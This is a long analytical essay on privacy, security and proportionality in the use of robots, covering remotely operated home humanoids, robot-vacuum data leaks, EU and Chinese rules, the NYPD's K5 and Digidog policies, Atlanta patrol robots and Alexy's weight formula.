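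Filtering the whole image, rather than hiding particular objects, means the software doesn't have to identify what is private. To hide a tax letter, for example, it would have to recognise the letter, and it would sometimes fail. The disadvantage is that a filter strong enough to make the letter unreadable also obscures everything else, so the operator may work more slowly, make more mistakes or have to concentrate harder. An evaluation should measure errors, time and mental effort as well as how private the picture looks, because a filter that residents like could still cause more accidents.

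It also matters a great deal which task the researchers choose. The following examples are hypothetical, but they illustrate how much the result could vary:

| Task | What the operator has to see | What a filter can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a basket down the corridor | Walls, steps and obstacles | Almost everything else |
| Folding laundry | The edges and shape of each garment | Faces and photos, but not the underwear |
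| Sorting the post | Names on the envelopes | The room, but not who writes to her |
| Fetching a medicine | The label | The room, but not what she takes |
| Helping someone who has fallen | Her face, her injuries and how she is lying | Very little |

In the corridor, the conflict between safety and privacy mostly disappears, because the operator can steer around the furniture by seeing only plain outlines, and the mother loses nothing by hiding the rest. Blurring can't resolve the conflict over the medicine, because the label the operator needs to read is itself the private information. NEO could instead ask the mother to read the label aloud, if she can, or learn to recognise the box without help.

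Where the filtering happens is just as important. If the robot blurs the picture before sending it, the company never receives the original. If the company's server does the blurring, the operator sees the same picture, but the company has the original and could keep it, lose it or use it for training. Researchers can't distinguish between these two designs if they only ask participants what they can see on a screen.

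### When someone has fallen

Suppose the mother falls in the hallway while an operator is putting away her shopping. He sees a blurred shape on the floor and can't tell whether she has broken her hip or is looking for an earring. To decide whether to call an ambulance, he needs to see whether she is in pain, bleeding or breathing oddly, and the blur hides these details. It protected her privacy while he was putting away the shopping, but now somebody has to decide when to remove it.

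The operator could lift the blur himself. He would have the best view of the situation, but the blur would protect the resident only as long as every operator behaved well. The robot could record each time an operator lifted the blur and show her the record, which would discourage operators from looking out of curiosity but wouldn't stop them.

The robot could lift the blur automatically when it detects a fall. Even a fairly good detector would often expose her unnecessarily, because real falls are rare. If it gave a false alarm once a fortnight and she fell once a year, operators would see her without the blur about 26 times unnecessarily for each real fall. A less sensitive detector would expose her less often but miss more falls.

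It would be better for the robot to ask her whether she needs help, and to lift the blur if she says yes or doesn't answer within, say, 20 seconds. Most false alarms would end with an irritated "no", and a woman who had lost consciousness would wait 20 seconds longer. Asking is much less risky here than outside the bedroom, where a burglar could hear the question. A confused woman might still say she was fine after hitting her head.

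The design could also change who sees the picture, as Nissenbaum's account of privacy suggests. If the mother is injured, the employee who puts away the shopping could pass the call to a nurse. She might accept a nurse seeing her half-dressed on the bathroom floor, though she would never accept the same from him. He would need only enough information to know that he should transfer the call.

None of this helps if the robot isn't in the room. Many people would mark the bathroom as off limits first, but its wet floor also makes it a likely place for a fall. A sensor that detects someone lying on the floor without recording a picture could partly make up for the robot's absence, and it would cost less than a humanoid bought for this purpose.

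### People who change their habits

Filters protect a resident's privacy from the operator, but she doesn't see the filtered video and may behave as if the operator could see everything. In *The Effect of Monitoring by Cameras and Robots on the Privacy Enhancing Behaviors of Older Adults*, Caine, Šabanović and Carter (2012) studied how older people responded to a camera, a stationary robot and a mobile robot, all meant to help them keep living at home. They looked at what participants did as well as what they said, and found that participants changed their behaviour to protect their privacy.

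A survey about comfort could easily miss how people restrict their behavior when a robot is filming them. A woman might tell a researcher that she doesn't mind the robot and still stop singing in the kitchen, get dressed in the dark or keep her friends away. Getting dressed in the dark also makes a fall more likely, so the monitoring could cause some of the accidents it is supposed to detect. Studies of monitoring could also be misleading, because a week with no risky behavior on camera may only mean that she did the risky things off camera.

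Some of these changes may fade as people get used to the robot, but that wouldn't mean they had agreed to being watched. 1X could help residents judge what to hide by showing them on a tablet what the operator sees, with the blur applied. The mother might go back to singing if she saw that she appears as a grey shape, and she would know to put her bank statement in a drawer if she could read it on the screen.

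### Leaks and break-ins

Robot vacuum cleaners have been in homes much longer than humanoids and give some idea of what could go wrong. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 took pictures in testers' homes to train the company's AI. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures, and some shared pictures, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. According to SMARTmania, the testers had agreed to the data collection, and both iRobot and the labelling company said that the sharing broke their contracts.

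In 2024, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that hackers had taken over Ecovacs vacuums in several American homes. The hackers shouted racist abuse through the speakers and could see through the cameras. In February 2026, The Verge reported on a man who had only wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum with a games controller. He found that he could access thousands of other people's vacuums, including their camera pictures and floor plans, because the company's servers didn't properly check which customer was entitled to which robot.

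The three cases would need different remedies. Stronger passwords and encryption would not have protected the woman on the toilet, because the people who leaked her picture had permission to look at it. Customers could not have prevented the DJI flaw by being careful, because it was on the company's side. Each company presumably has more reason to be careful now, but the later ones already had more reason after the Roomba pictures became public, and they still had problems.

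A hacked humanoid could do more harm than a hacked vacuum. A vacuum films ankles and the undersides of tables, and it can't get past a closed door. NEO films from the height of an adult, and 1X advertises that it can open the door for guests. Someone who took control of it might be able to read letters, find out when the mother is asleep and let a burglar in, even though her son may have bought the robot to keep strangers out. The failure of information security would then also be a failure of physical security.

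### Duties for manufacturers in Europe

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, deals with flaws of this kind. It covers most products that connect to a network or another device, including home robots. Manufacturers must not sell a product with known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. They must make the default settings secure, protect the product against unauthorised access, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The product may process only the data it needs for its intended purpose, and users must be able to delete their data permanently.

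The duties apply in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. The product design requirements apply from 11 December 2027. If 1X starts selling NEO in Europe early in 2027, the robots it sells before then won't have to meet the design requirements unless 1X later modifies those robots substantially.

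The Act should make break-ins like those at Ecovacs and DJI less likely. It does much less about an operator whom the owner has let in, because that access is authorised. The limit on data may add little protection, because it depends on the product's purpose, which the manufacturer describes. If that purpose includes doing the laundry with remote help, video of the laundry is necessary data. The limit might still stop a company from recording sound during a chore that the operator can do by sight.

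### China's proposed standard for humanoid robots

China is considering rules that deal more directly with how humanoid robots behave towards people. In December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited comments on a proposal to develop a mandatory national ethics standard. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, which draws on a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists the main requirements:

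- **Data:** Companies would need people's informed consent and would have to encrypt stored biometric data, such as faces. They would have to delete data within set time limits and irreversibly erase everything on a robot before scrapping it.
- **Private settings:** Robots would need safeguards that switch on automatically.
- **Confirmation:** Users would have to confirm explicitly, in advance, any intimate physical contact.
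- **Reminders:** A robot would have to make clear, the whole time it is on, that it is a machine.
- **Emotional attachment:** Robots could not encourage users to depend on them emotionally, and users could turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch.

These rules are not yet binding. AiSeek's *China's humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026) gives the comment period as 3 to 9 December and reports that the standard is one of nine in development, each on an 18-month cycle. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August the same ministry allowed about a month for comments on a wider plan for at least 100 humanoid-robot standards by 2028. That plan also calls for standards on ethics and social impact.

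HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* reports that the manufacturers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech took part in drafting the ethics proposal. They know what a robot can do, which helps keep the rules realistic, but they benefit from rules that are easy for them to meet. A woman whose care home is about to buy a humanoid would have had seven days to hear about the proposal and respond.

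Deletion deadlines would reduce the harm of a leak by leaving fewer recordings to steal. The deadlines would have to be short to help much, because the pictures of Roomba testers could have spread within a day. Erasing a robot's data before scrapping it would protect people who might forget that the robot still held a map of their home.

Requiring confirmation is a sensible way to stop a robot from washing or lifting someone without asking. But a woman who is unconscious on the bathroom floor can't confirm anything, so the standard would need either an exception or a way to agree beforehand. Automatic safeguards for private settings have the same problem, because a camera that switches off at the bathroom door protects her privacy but also prevents the remote operator from seeing that she has fallen.

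The rule about reminding people that they are talking to a robot would suit a robot that talks like a friend, especially with someone who has dementia and might mistake the robot for a person. But it could mislead people about a robot under remote control. A NEO that followed the rule would keep identifying itself as a robot while an employee in a headset was looking at the mother's kitchen. A reminder that a person was watching would serve her better.

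## Police and private patrol robots

Police departments, landlords and shopping centres use patrol robots for physical security. The robots contribute mostly by watching people, and they work among bystanders, whereas a home robot usually works for somebody who wanted it. Patrol robots decide very little themselves, because people settle most of the hard questions, either beforehand in contracts and written policies or on the spot by speaking through the robot's loudspeaker.

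### The K5 in Times Square

On 22 September 2023, New York's mayor, Eric Adams, introduced a police robot at the Times Square subway station. The K5, from the Californian firm Knightscope, is egg-shaped, stands 1.57 metres tall, weighs 180 kilograms and moves on wheels at walking pace. It has four high-definition cameras, an infrared camera, 16 microphones and a loudspeaker. The fullest public account of the trial is *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2024), an audit by the city's inspector general for the police.

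Adams, quoted in the audit, promised that the robot would patrol from midnight to 6 a.m. for two months, always with a police officer, and would stay off the platforms. It would record video for use after an emergency or a crime, but it would not record audio or use facial recognition. Riders could press a button to speak to a person.

The mayor's promise about audio doesn't match the written policy, so a rider could have found two official answers about whether the robot was recording her conversation. The NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023), the policy that covered the robot, refers in one passage to keeping its "video" for 30 days and in another to keeping its "data" for 30 days. The New York City Department of Investigation took this to include sound and called it accurate. The help button needed working microphones, so the mayor may have meant only that nobody would store the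 audio.

Adams also presented the K5 as a bargain because it cost less than the minimum wage and took no meal or bathroom breaks. According to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*, the police reportedly paid $9 an hour and $12,250 in total, enough for about 57 days of round-the-clock rental. If the robot patrolled only six hours a night, each hour of patrol cost about $36, plus the pay of the officer beside it.

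The robot seems to have done little patrolling. WABC's *NYPD security robot that patrolled Times Square subway station* (2024) reports that officers escorted it throughout its run and that it couldn't leave the station's block-long mezzanine because it couldn't use stairs. A security officer at the station said that the police never let it do anything and that he rarely saw it away from its charger. By the time the police confirmed the end of the trial in February 2024, it had reportedly been in storage since early December. Hell Gate's *Even the NYPD Thought the Knightscope K5 Was a Joke*, based on newly obtained police documents, suggests that the department wasn't impressed either.

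The city has published no evidence that the K5 affected crime. Adams had said that officials would assess its effectiveness, but when the inspector general asked for records of the outcome, the police supplied only a deployment plan, dated two weeks after the patrols began. Crime figures for the station wouldn't have shown whether the robot had an effect, because an officer stood next to it, and an officer alone might have deterred the same people. To measure the robot's effect, the police would have had to compare nights when the officer had the robot with nights when he didn't.

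### Searching the footage later

On the day of the launch, S.T.O.P. (2023), a New York privacy group, warned that the police might feed the robot's footage into their existing facial recognition systems. Its director, Albert Fox Cahn, said no binding policy prevented this, according to JOLT Digest's *Under the Watchful, Unblinking Eye*.

The mayor's promise and Cahn's warning are compatible. The robot's policy barred its cameras from using facial recognition, but it let the police use the footage in criminal investigations and share it with prosecutors. An earlier edition of the NYPD's facial recognition policy allowed investigators to run searches on unknown faces from video or photos they had obtained during an investigation. Under those rules, a detective could later use facial recognition to try to identify someone the K5 had filmed.

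The 30-day storage limit also has a large exception, because police move footage relevant to an investigation into their case files. Under the NYPD's 2023 policy, the department must keep records of a misdemeanour case for at least five years after it closes, those of most felonies for at least 25 years, and those of a homicide permanently. Even when an investigation finds that no adult committed an offence, the department must keep the records for at least five years.

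Under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the department doesn't identify people live, and EU law also restricts live identification. Software compares the unknown face with a collection of police photos, which the earlier edition describes as arrest and parole pictures. Trained investigators then review the candidates. A commuter who has never been arrested should therefore not turn up in the results. But the software can wrongly match his face to someone in the collection, so people with an arrest photo are most at risk from a false match, even if they have never been to Times Square.

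A detective can also get around the policy. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* describes a case in which a fire marshal gave an NYPD detective access to Clearview, a commercial service with a much larger collection of faces. The judge noted that the NYPD prohibits comparisons with photos from outside its own collection. She could judge the search by that rule, but the rule had not prevented it.

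Audacy's *'WELCOME TO NYC, K5'* quotes another of Cahn's objections, that one more camera was pointless in one of the most heavily watched places on the planet. This somewhat weakens his privacy objection, because if cameras already film everyone in the station, the robot gives detectives few new faces. It might still give them clearer images, since the K5 films at eye level. The police released so few records that outsiders can't tell whether anyone ever searched its footage for a face.

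### Which rules cover which robot

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish an "impact and use policy" for each surveillance technology. The policy must describe what the technology can do, who may use it, how long the police keep the data, who else may see the data, and the technology's known effects on health and safety. The police must post a draft at least 90 days before they use a new technology. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner must consider the comments. When the police enhance an existing technology or put it to a new use, they need only publish an addendum, and the public gets no comment period.

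In April 2023 the police announced the K5 together with two new Digidogs, four-legged Spot robots made by Boston Dynamics. They issued policy addenda for the K5 but none for the Digidogs, because an existing policy mentioned an earlier Digidog model. The Legal Aid Society complained that the new technologies needed their own policies, and JOLT Digest's article made the same argument about the K5.

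The New York City Department of Investigation agreed with the critics about the Digidog but not about the K5. The Act defines surveillance technology by the information it can collect. The K5 drove itself around among the public every night, at least in theory, but its cameras collect much the same information as fixed cameras. Although officers steered the Digidog by remote control and the city had used one only five times, it has an arm that can open a door and a camera on the end of the arm to look inside. One of the new robots could also make three-dimensional scans and one could detect gases, but no policy mentioned any of these abilities.

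The inspector general's broader criticism was that the police grouped different technologies under one policy. The same policy covered the K5, the Digidog, cameras on poles, cameras that officers throw and handheld scopes. It stated that the equipment had no known health or safety issues. That is plausible for a camera on a pole, but in 2016 a K5 had run over a toddler in a Californian shopping centre. The policy also required officers to request each use of a camera and get a supervisor's approval, whereas the K5 had standing permission to follow its route every night. The department's inventory also referred to the wrong camera policy for the K5.

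The police replied that the Act doesn't require a separate policy and comment period for every type of hardware. They have a point, because they already had 36 policies, and adding one for each camera model would make it harder for the public to find anything important. The inspector general proposed a reasonable compromise of grouping technologies only if they are substantially similar in what they can do and how officers use them. The department had rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations in the previous audit.

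Officials repeated the findings on both robots to the City Council in February 2025 (citymeetings.nyc, *Findings on DigiDog and other surveillance technologies from 2023 report*, 2025). Local Law 56 of 2025 then amended the POST Act, and on 4 February 2026 the police published separate policies for tactical, throwable and submersible robots. The NYPD's list of policies gives no comment period for these three, only a note that the department had "de-grouped" them.

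The NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) covers the Digidog and two tracked robots. An operator at the scene must control them manually. Officers may not use them for surveillance, routine patrol or crowd control, or fit them with weapons or facial recognition. The policy now lists physical risks such as falls and trapped fingers. It also allows a supervisor in one of two specialist units to authorise a Digidog, which previously only the Chief of Department, the highest-ranking uniformed officer, could do.

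The department also doesn't record what these robots see or hear. This protects the privacy of anyone nearby, but a family who thought officers had sent a robot into the wrong flat would have no video to support their complaint. They could only ask for the log, in which officers note the time, place and purpose of each use.

None of the new robot policies covers a machine that patrols by itself, and the NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2026) now applies only to pole and handheld cameras. To bring back the K5, the police would presumably have to propose a policy for it and wait 90 days.

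Most of the ethical decisions in the K5 trial were made in documents like these. The robot used its sensors to avoid collisions and could alert officers to dangerously high temperatures. It didn't decide whether to record, how long to keep the video, who could watch it or whether a detective could search it for a face. The K5 can also detect people in restricted areas by itself, according to Route Fifty's *NYPD pilots GPS darts, autonomous patroller and reintroduces robot dog* (2023). The NYPD's policy ruled out software that analyses the video in this way, but another customer could allow it.

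Citizens can read these policies and a council can change them, but reading them doesn't reveal whether anyone followed them. The inspector general couldn't determine whether the police had followed the policy for the K5, because they provided so few records.

### Robot dogs at apartment complexes in Atlanta

Undaunted, a company, runs robot dogs at apartment complexes and construction sites around Atlanta. WSB-TV (2026) showed a video from one of the robots of two teenagers who had been looking into parked cars. The robot approached and ordered them to move away because the area was restricted, and they ran.

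The voice may well have been a person's. Undaunted's founder, Bryan Dinner, says that someone is on the other end of every robot and can talk to anyone on the property. He says this lets his staff calm a situation without putting anyone in danger. The operator's position resembles that of the remote experts who guide home robots, except that the operator watches people who did not book a session. The company also works with the Atlanta police and DeKalb County, but WSB-TV doesn't describe any case in which an operator called the police or explain what would lead one to do so.

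The evidence that the robots work comes from the company, the property manager and one resident. The manager, Carlos Cabello, says that people used to sell drugs and break into cars in the car park at night. Now 99.5% of the apartments have tenants and only one is vacant, which implies that the complex has about 200 apartments. The resident says she feels safer and no longer hears gunshots, screaming or fighting.

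The occupancy figure is very weak evidence about crime. Cabello gives no figure from before the robot arrived, and he calls the current rate steady. Rents and the local housing market also affect vacancies, and tenants might stay because they can't afford to move. In a complex of 200 apartments, five more vacancies would lower the rate by only 2.5 points.

The resident's report is better evidence. Gunshots are hard to miss, and someone who lives there would probably notice if they stopped. Feeling safe is also valuable in itself, especially to people who were afraid to walk to their cars. But she is one of perhaps several hundred tenants, and she can't know why the noise stopped. The complex also has conventional security, and the people who sold drugs in its car park may have moved to another one nearby. Police reports from before and after the robot arrived, for this complex and others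 nearby, would be much better evidence.

The critics quoted in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* were discussing security robots in general. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, says that AI can't handle the ambiguous situations guards meet every day. This objection applies less to Undaunted, where a person does the talking, than to a robot that issues warnings by itself. Brian Hofer, who runs a privacy group, objects to mass surveillance that nobody can hide from. A human operator makes this problem worse, because a stranger can watch the residents come and go.

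The law professor Andrew Ferguson calls the robots "security theater", meaning that they show someone is responding to crime but do little about it. He accepts that visible cameras may sometimes deter people, but says it isn't clear that robots prevent or solve crimes better than humans do. A deterrent has to be visible, so some theater is necessary, but it stops working when people learn that nothing follows the warning. In Tempe, Arizona, a security robot from another company, Daxbot, ordered a man named Adam Pioth to leave the premises. He outwitted it, and a television comedy show aired the video.

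### Twenty-one deployments

The same article reports an investigation by Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom, which found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015. At least 13 had ended. Besides New York, these are the cases it describes in most detail:

| Place | Robots | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin, Ohio | One from Knightscope | The city ended a two-year pilot after less than 10 months, with no criminal incidents identified and no tickets or arrests |
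| San Antonio airport | One from Knightscope | In a one-month test it had trouble scanning badges and finding its way, and responded badly to door alarms |
| Salem, Oregon | Three from Daxbot | The city ended a three-month pilot in a parking garage, citing a lack of further funding |
| Tempe, Arizona | Several from Daxbot | The robots stopped ordering Pioth to leave, and later disappeared without explanation |

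Thirteen out of 21 is not a failure rate, because Proof News found the deployments by searching news articles and contacting customers. Robots that have accidents get more news coverage than robots that patrol for years without incident. Some of the 13 were also pilots with a planned end.

The evidence from Dublin and Salem doesn't show whether the robots worked. According to Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen*, Dublin had planned to spend $238,440 on two robots, but only one went into service, and the city collected no performance figures beyond arrests, cases and tickets. A lack of arrests could mean the robot frightened criminals away or that it did nothing. In Salem, complaints about the garage fell sharply after the robots left. A police sergeant said this could be a lingering effect of the patrols or the result of new traffic-calming devices.

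Robots for emergencies are doing better than patrol robots. Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025) reports that about 2,000 Spot robots are in operation worldwide, according to Boston Dynamics, and that police departments are among a growing number of users. Bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s. These robots are sent to known dangers, such as a building with an armed man inside, so an officer can easily explain why the robot is filming. A patrol robot has to film hundreds of people who are doing nothing wrong in case one of them later does.

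### What people expect of a security robot

For *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023), Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in 2020. They showed participants pictures of a K5 in an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential neighbourhood. The invitations mentioned robots in public places but not security, to avoid attracting only people with strong views on policing.

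Participants would accept a robot's surveillance in exchange for crime prevention in places where they saw a heightened risk. They objected to facial recognition because it could identify people who had not committed a crime. Adams's promise for the K5 closely matches these views, which may be why the possibility of searching the footage later caused such an argument. A person who accepts a camera on the understanding that it won't identify her has good reason to object if a detective can later identify her from the footage.

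Participants also disagreed about who would benefit from security robots. Some worried about their use in marginalised communities, while women saw some advantages in them. Marcu and colleagues had no Black participants, a serious gap in a study about American policing, and most of the participants were under 35 and had a degree. The 17 interviews can show what kinds of concern exist but not how common each one is, and they are a poor guide to what tenants in Atlanta think.

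Participants were also unsure how much the robots did by themselves, which is understandable. Knightscope calls the K5 fully autonomous, but it followed a route that people had programmed, with an officer at its side. Undaunted's robot looks autonomous, but a person speaks through it. Whether a person is speaking matters to anyone the robot stops, because a teenager who has dropped his keys can explain himself to an operator but not to a recording. Marcu and colleagues recommend telling the public from the start how autonomous a robot is.

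### Who decides, and who can say no

The robots in New York and Atlanta divide the work with people in different ways:

| Decision | K5 | Undaunted's robot dogs | Digidog, 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to go | Police programmed the route | Not reported | The operator |
| What to flag | The robot flags dangerous heat; officers judge the rest | Not reported | The operator |
| Whom to speak to | Riders press a button | A remote operator, by the company's account | The operator |
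| What happens to the video | Deleted after 30 days unless an investigation needs it | Not reported | Not recorded |

The gaps in the middle column matter most to the people in the car park. If software picks out people who look suspicious and the operator sees only those, the software's errors will affect whom he challenges. If he watches everything himself, the errors will be his own. Either way, they affect people who look out of place, such as a tenant's cousin who can't find the right door. A false alarm does the company almost no harm, and the cousin is unlikely to complain to the landlord because he isn't a tenant.

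In New York, riders who disliked the K5 could avoid the mezzanine, write to the mayor or complain to the inspector general, but they had no formal chance to comment before it arrived. Public anger can still force a robot's withdrawal, as it did in the first Digidog trial in 2021. *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017) describes how an animal shelter dropped a Knightscope robot in 2017 after a report that it was there to "deter" homeless encampments. The shelter said it had received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism. It promised to seek a more consensual local approach in future, but it had removed the robot because of strangers' threats, and there is no sign that either side had asked for the views of the people in the encampments.

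Tenants have less say over private patrol robots than voters have over police ones. In Atlanta, management decided to try the robot, and a tenant who objects can move out when her lease ends, if she can find another place she can afford. Her visitors never even signed a lease. The POST Act wouldn't help tenants or visitors even in New York, because it covers only technology that the police operate or direct. A landlord there could put a K5 in the lobby without publishing a policy under the Act, and give the police the video if they asked for it.

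## The legal test of proportionality

If a landlord in Europe put a K5 security robot in his lobby, a court could ask whether he was entitled to film everyone who came home. European judges often settle such questions with the proportionality test, which requires a limit on a right to be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. The test is needed only if security and privacy conflict, and some scholars think they conflict less often than politicians claim.

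### Do security and privacy trade off?

After the attacks of September 2001, many people said that the balance between liberty and security had to change. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron questioned this image in a 2003 article, partly because a minority may lose liberty while everyone else gains security, whereas talk of a balance suggests that everyone gives up some liberty and gets some security back. In the Atlanta car park, most tenants may sleep better while the robot orders away whoever looks out of place. Waldron also wanted evidence that a loss of liberty brings real security and not just the impression that someone is doing something. It is fair to ask for the same evidence about the Atlanta robot, because it spent much of its trial beside its charger.

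Like Waldron, *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* questions the image of a scale, and it offers an alternative from the social contract tradition. In that tradition, people set up a state in order to be safe, and nobody can enjoy liberty without personal safety, so the two can't be on opposite sides of a scale. This argument is more convincing for bombings than for bicycle theft, which annoys a tenant but leaves them no less free.

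The law professor Daniel Solove argues in *Nothing to Hide* (2011) that the trade-off between security and privacy is false. He says protecting privacy usually means keeping a surveillance programme and adding limits, such as a warrant or outside supervision, although the programme's defenders often ask people to choose between it and their privacy. The ban on facial recognition for the K5 was such a limit, and the robot could still patrol.

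Research on public opinion also counts against the idea of a simple trade-off between privacy and security. In focus groups and surveys, Europeans who trusted their political institutions tended to think that surveillance made them safer. Those who suspected the government's intentions saw the same technologies mainly as a threat to their privacy. Neither group seemed to be trading privacy for security. *Beyond the security paradox*, by Pavone, Ball and colleagues, analyses 12 citizen summits in nine European countries and draws ten criteria for a good security policy from what the participants said. CORDIS's *Final publishable summary report* on SurPRISE, an EU research project, concludes that the trade-off model is far too simple to guide policy. It also reports that citizens worried mostly about economic and social problems, while governments concentrated on using surveillance against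 crime and terrorism.

This is good evidence about how people judge surveillance, but it can't show how much it harms them, since someone who trusts the police can lose privacy without noticing. Better design removes many conflicts, as it did for the operator who could steer a home robot by plain outlines, but not all of them. A robot looking for one face in a crowd has to examine the other faces too. Benjamin Wittes remarks in Brookings' *Against a crude balance* that the image of balance tends to return after people reject it, and cases like this are probably one reason.

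### The four steps

Suppose a thief keeps stealing bicycles from a public car park, and the police want a patrol robot to look for him. A court would usually check first that the police have a legitimate aim. Catching a thief is one, but finding out whom a troublesome journalist meets there is not. The test has three more steps, and the most influential account of them is by the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. His *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014) illustrates them with decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

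- **Suitability:** The measure has to do something for its aim. The court struck down a rule that made falconers pass a shooting exam, because shooting has nothing to do with falconry. A robot whose cameras couldn't see in a dark car park would fail for the same reason.
- **Necessity:** If another measure works about as well and interferes less, the authorities have to use that one. Germany had banned puffed-rice Easter rabbits because shoppers might take them for chocolate. The court rejected the ban, since a label would have protected shoppers equally well.
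- **Balance:** The more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Lawyers also call this step proportionality in the narrower sense.

Few measures fail the suitability test, because almost anything helps a little. Necessity is much harder to meet, and most of Solove's argument concerns it. If the robot could catch the thief just as well under stricter limits, the police would have to accept those limits.

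The tests of suitability and necessity are meant to avoid losses that benefit nobody. *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* (Alexy, 2003) adds that this works only if the less intrusive measure does not harm a third interest. Lockable bicycle sheds would protect the bicycles without filming anyone, but if the city paid for them by closing a library, the library's users would lose, and the city would have to balance the interests after all.

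### The weight formula

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expresses the last step as a formula. With security as principle 1 and privacy as principle 2, it is:

*W* = (*I*₁ · *W*₁ · *R*₁) / (*I*₂ · *W*₂ · *R*₂)

*I*₁ is how badly security would suffer if the police did not use the measure, and *I*₂ is how badly privacy would suffer if they did. Each can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the abstract weights, or how important each principle is regardless of the case. For example, the right to life has a greater abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. *R*₁ and *R*₂ are how reliable the factual assumptions on each side are. An assumption can be reliable (1), plausible (1/2) or not evidently false (1/4).

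Security prevails and the police may use the measure if *W* is above 1, while privacy prevails if it is below 1. The numbers come from argument about the case, whereas a robot could learn the weight *w* from the mother's choices.

In this example, the abstract weights are equal, so they cancel out. The police first propose that the robot compare every face in the car park with a picture of the thief. Stopping the thefts is moderately important and the robot would plausibly help, so the value for security is 2 × 1/2 = 1. Scanning everyone's face is a serious interference with privacy and is certain to occur, so the value for privacy is 4 × 1 = 4. The ratio of security to privacy is 0.25, so the proposal fails.

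They then propose video that shows people only as blurred shapes, and claim the same benefit. The value for privacy is now 1 × 1 = 1, and the ratio is 1. Alexy calls this a stalemate, meaning that the constitution neither requires nor forbids the measure and the legislature may decide either way.

Blurred video would probably help less, since it might show when a bicycle disappears but not who took it. The table gives the results for different estimates of reliability.

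| Measure | How reliable is the claimed benefit? | Security | Privacy | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching every face | Plausible | 2 × 1/2 | 4 × 1 | 0.25 | Fails |
| Matching every face | Reliable | 2 × 1 | 4 × 1 | 0.5 | Fails |
| Blurred video | Not evidently false | 2 × 1/4 | 1 × 1 | 0.5 | Fails |
| Blurred video | Plausible | 2 × 1/2 | 1 × 1 | 1 | Stalemate |
| Blurred video | Reliable | 2 × 1 | 1 × 1 | 2 | Passes |

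Face matching fails the test even if it is sure to help, because protecting a bicycle does not justify a serious interference with everyone's privacy. For blurred video, the outcome depends on the estimate of how likely it is to help. This is a problem because hardly anyone who has used patrol robots has measured what they achieve, so the most the police can honestly claim may be that their estimate is "not evidently false".

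Uncertainty about the harm to privacy can help the robot pass the test. Suppose the police also don't know how well the blur works, so they call the harm to privacy light but only plausible. Privacy then gets 1 × 1/2, the ratio rises from 1 to 2, and the robot passes because nobody has checked what it does to people. Alexy intends an uncertain assumption to weaken whichever side relies on it, but here this gives the police a reason not to investigate the harm. A court can largely avoid the problem by counting the filming itself as an interference, whatever later happens to the video, because nobody doubts that the robot films.

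The formula can also reveal a court's unstated assumption. Alexy's example is the German court's decision that the state may prohibit cannabis. The court accepted that the ban's benefits were uncertain, which corresponds to a reliability of 1/2. Even if protecting public health had the maximum importance of 4, its weight would therefore be only 4 × 1/2 = 2. The loss of liberty was certain, so the ban could survive only if that loss was moderate at worst, though somebody facing prison for possession might well have called it serious.

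### Objections to weighing rights

Critics suspect the formula of false precision, and multiplying "serious" by "plausible" does look odd. Alexy agrees that nobody could place an interference on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, since lawyers sometimes struggle even to tell a light interference from a serious one. He allows at most nine steps, from "very light" to "very serious", because people can't justify a judgement they can't understand, and nobody understands a grade such as "seriously slightly moderate". In his 2014 article, Alexy adds that each number stands for a statement, such as "the interference with free expression is serious", that somebody has to defend with reasons.

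That answers the charge that the formula replaces argument with arithmetic, but the choice of numbers can still change the result. If light, moderate and serious counted as 1, 2 and 3, the benefits of the cannabis ban would come to at most 1.5, and the ban would fail unless the loss of liberty was light. Alexy doubles the numbers at each step because he thinks resistance to an interference should grow faster than the interference itself. His example is life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street. On the nine-step scale, doubling gives liberty a concrete weight of 256 in that case, while numbering the steps from 1 to 9 and subtracting gives it only 8. His reason is sensible, but it would also support tripling.

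SURVEILLE, a European research project, used a scale of this kind on real surveillance methods. Its lawyers scored the importance of the right and the depth of the intrusion, multiplied the two and adjusted the result for reliability (SURVEILLE, 2015). The final score ran from 0 to 16. Scheinin says in *Appendix to Guest Post by Martin Scheinin, EU-Funded Study* that the adjustment depended mainly on whether Europe's highest courts had decided similar cases, and that it could halve the score. A method too new for any court to have ruled on could therefore look half as intrusive as an established one, which would favour patrol robots for no good reason.

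The project compared the intrusion score with a separate usability score from 0 to 10. Only three of the ten points were for the security benefit. Three more were for low cost and three for features that protect privacy, so a cheap method could score higher on usability without preventing more crime.

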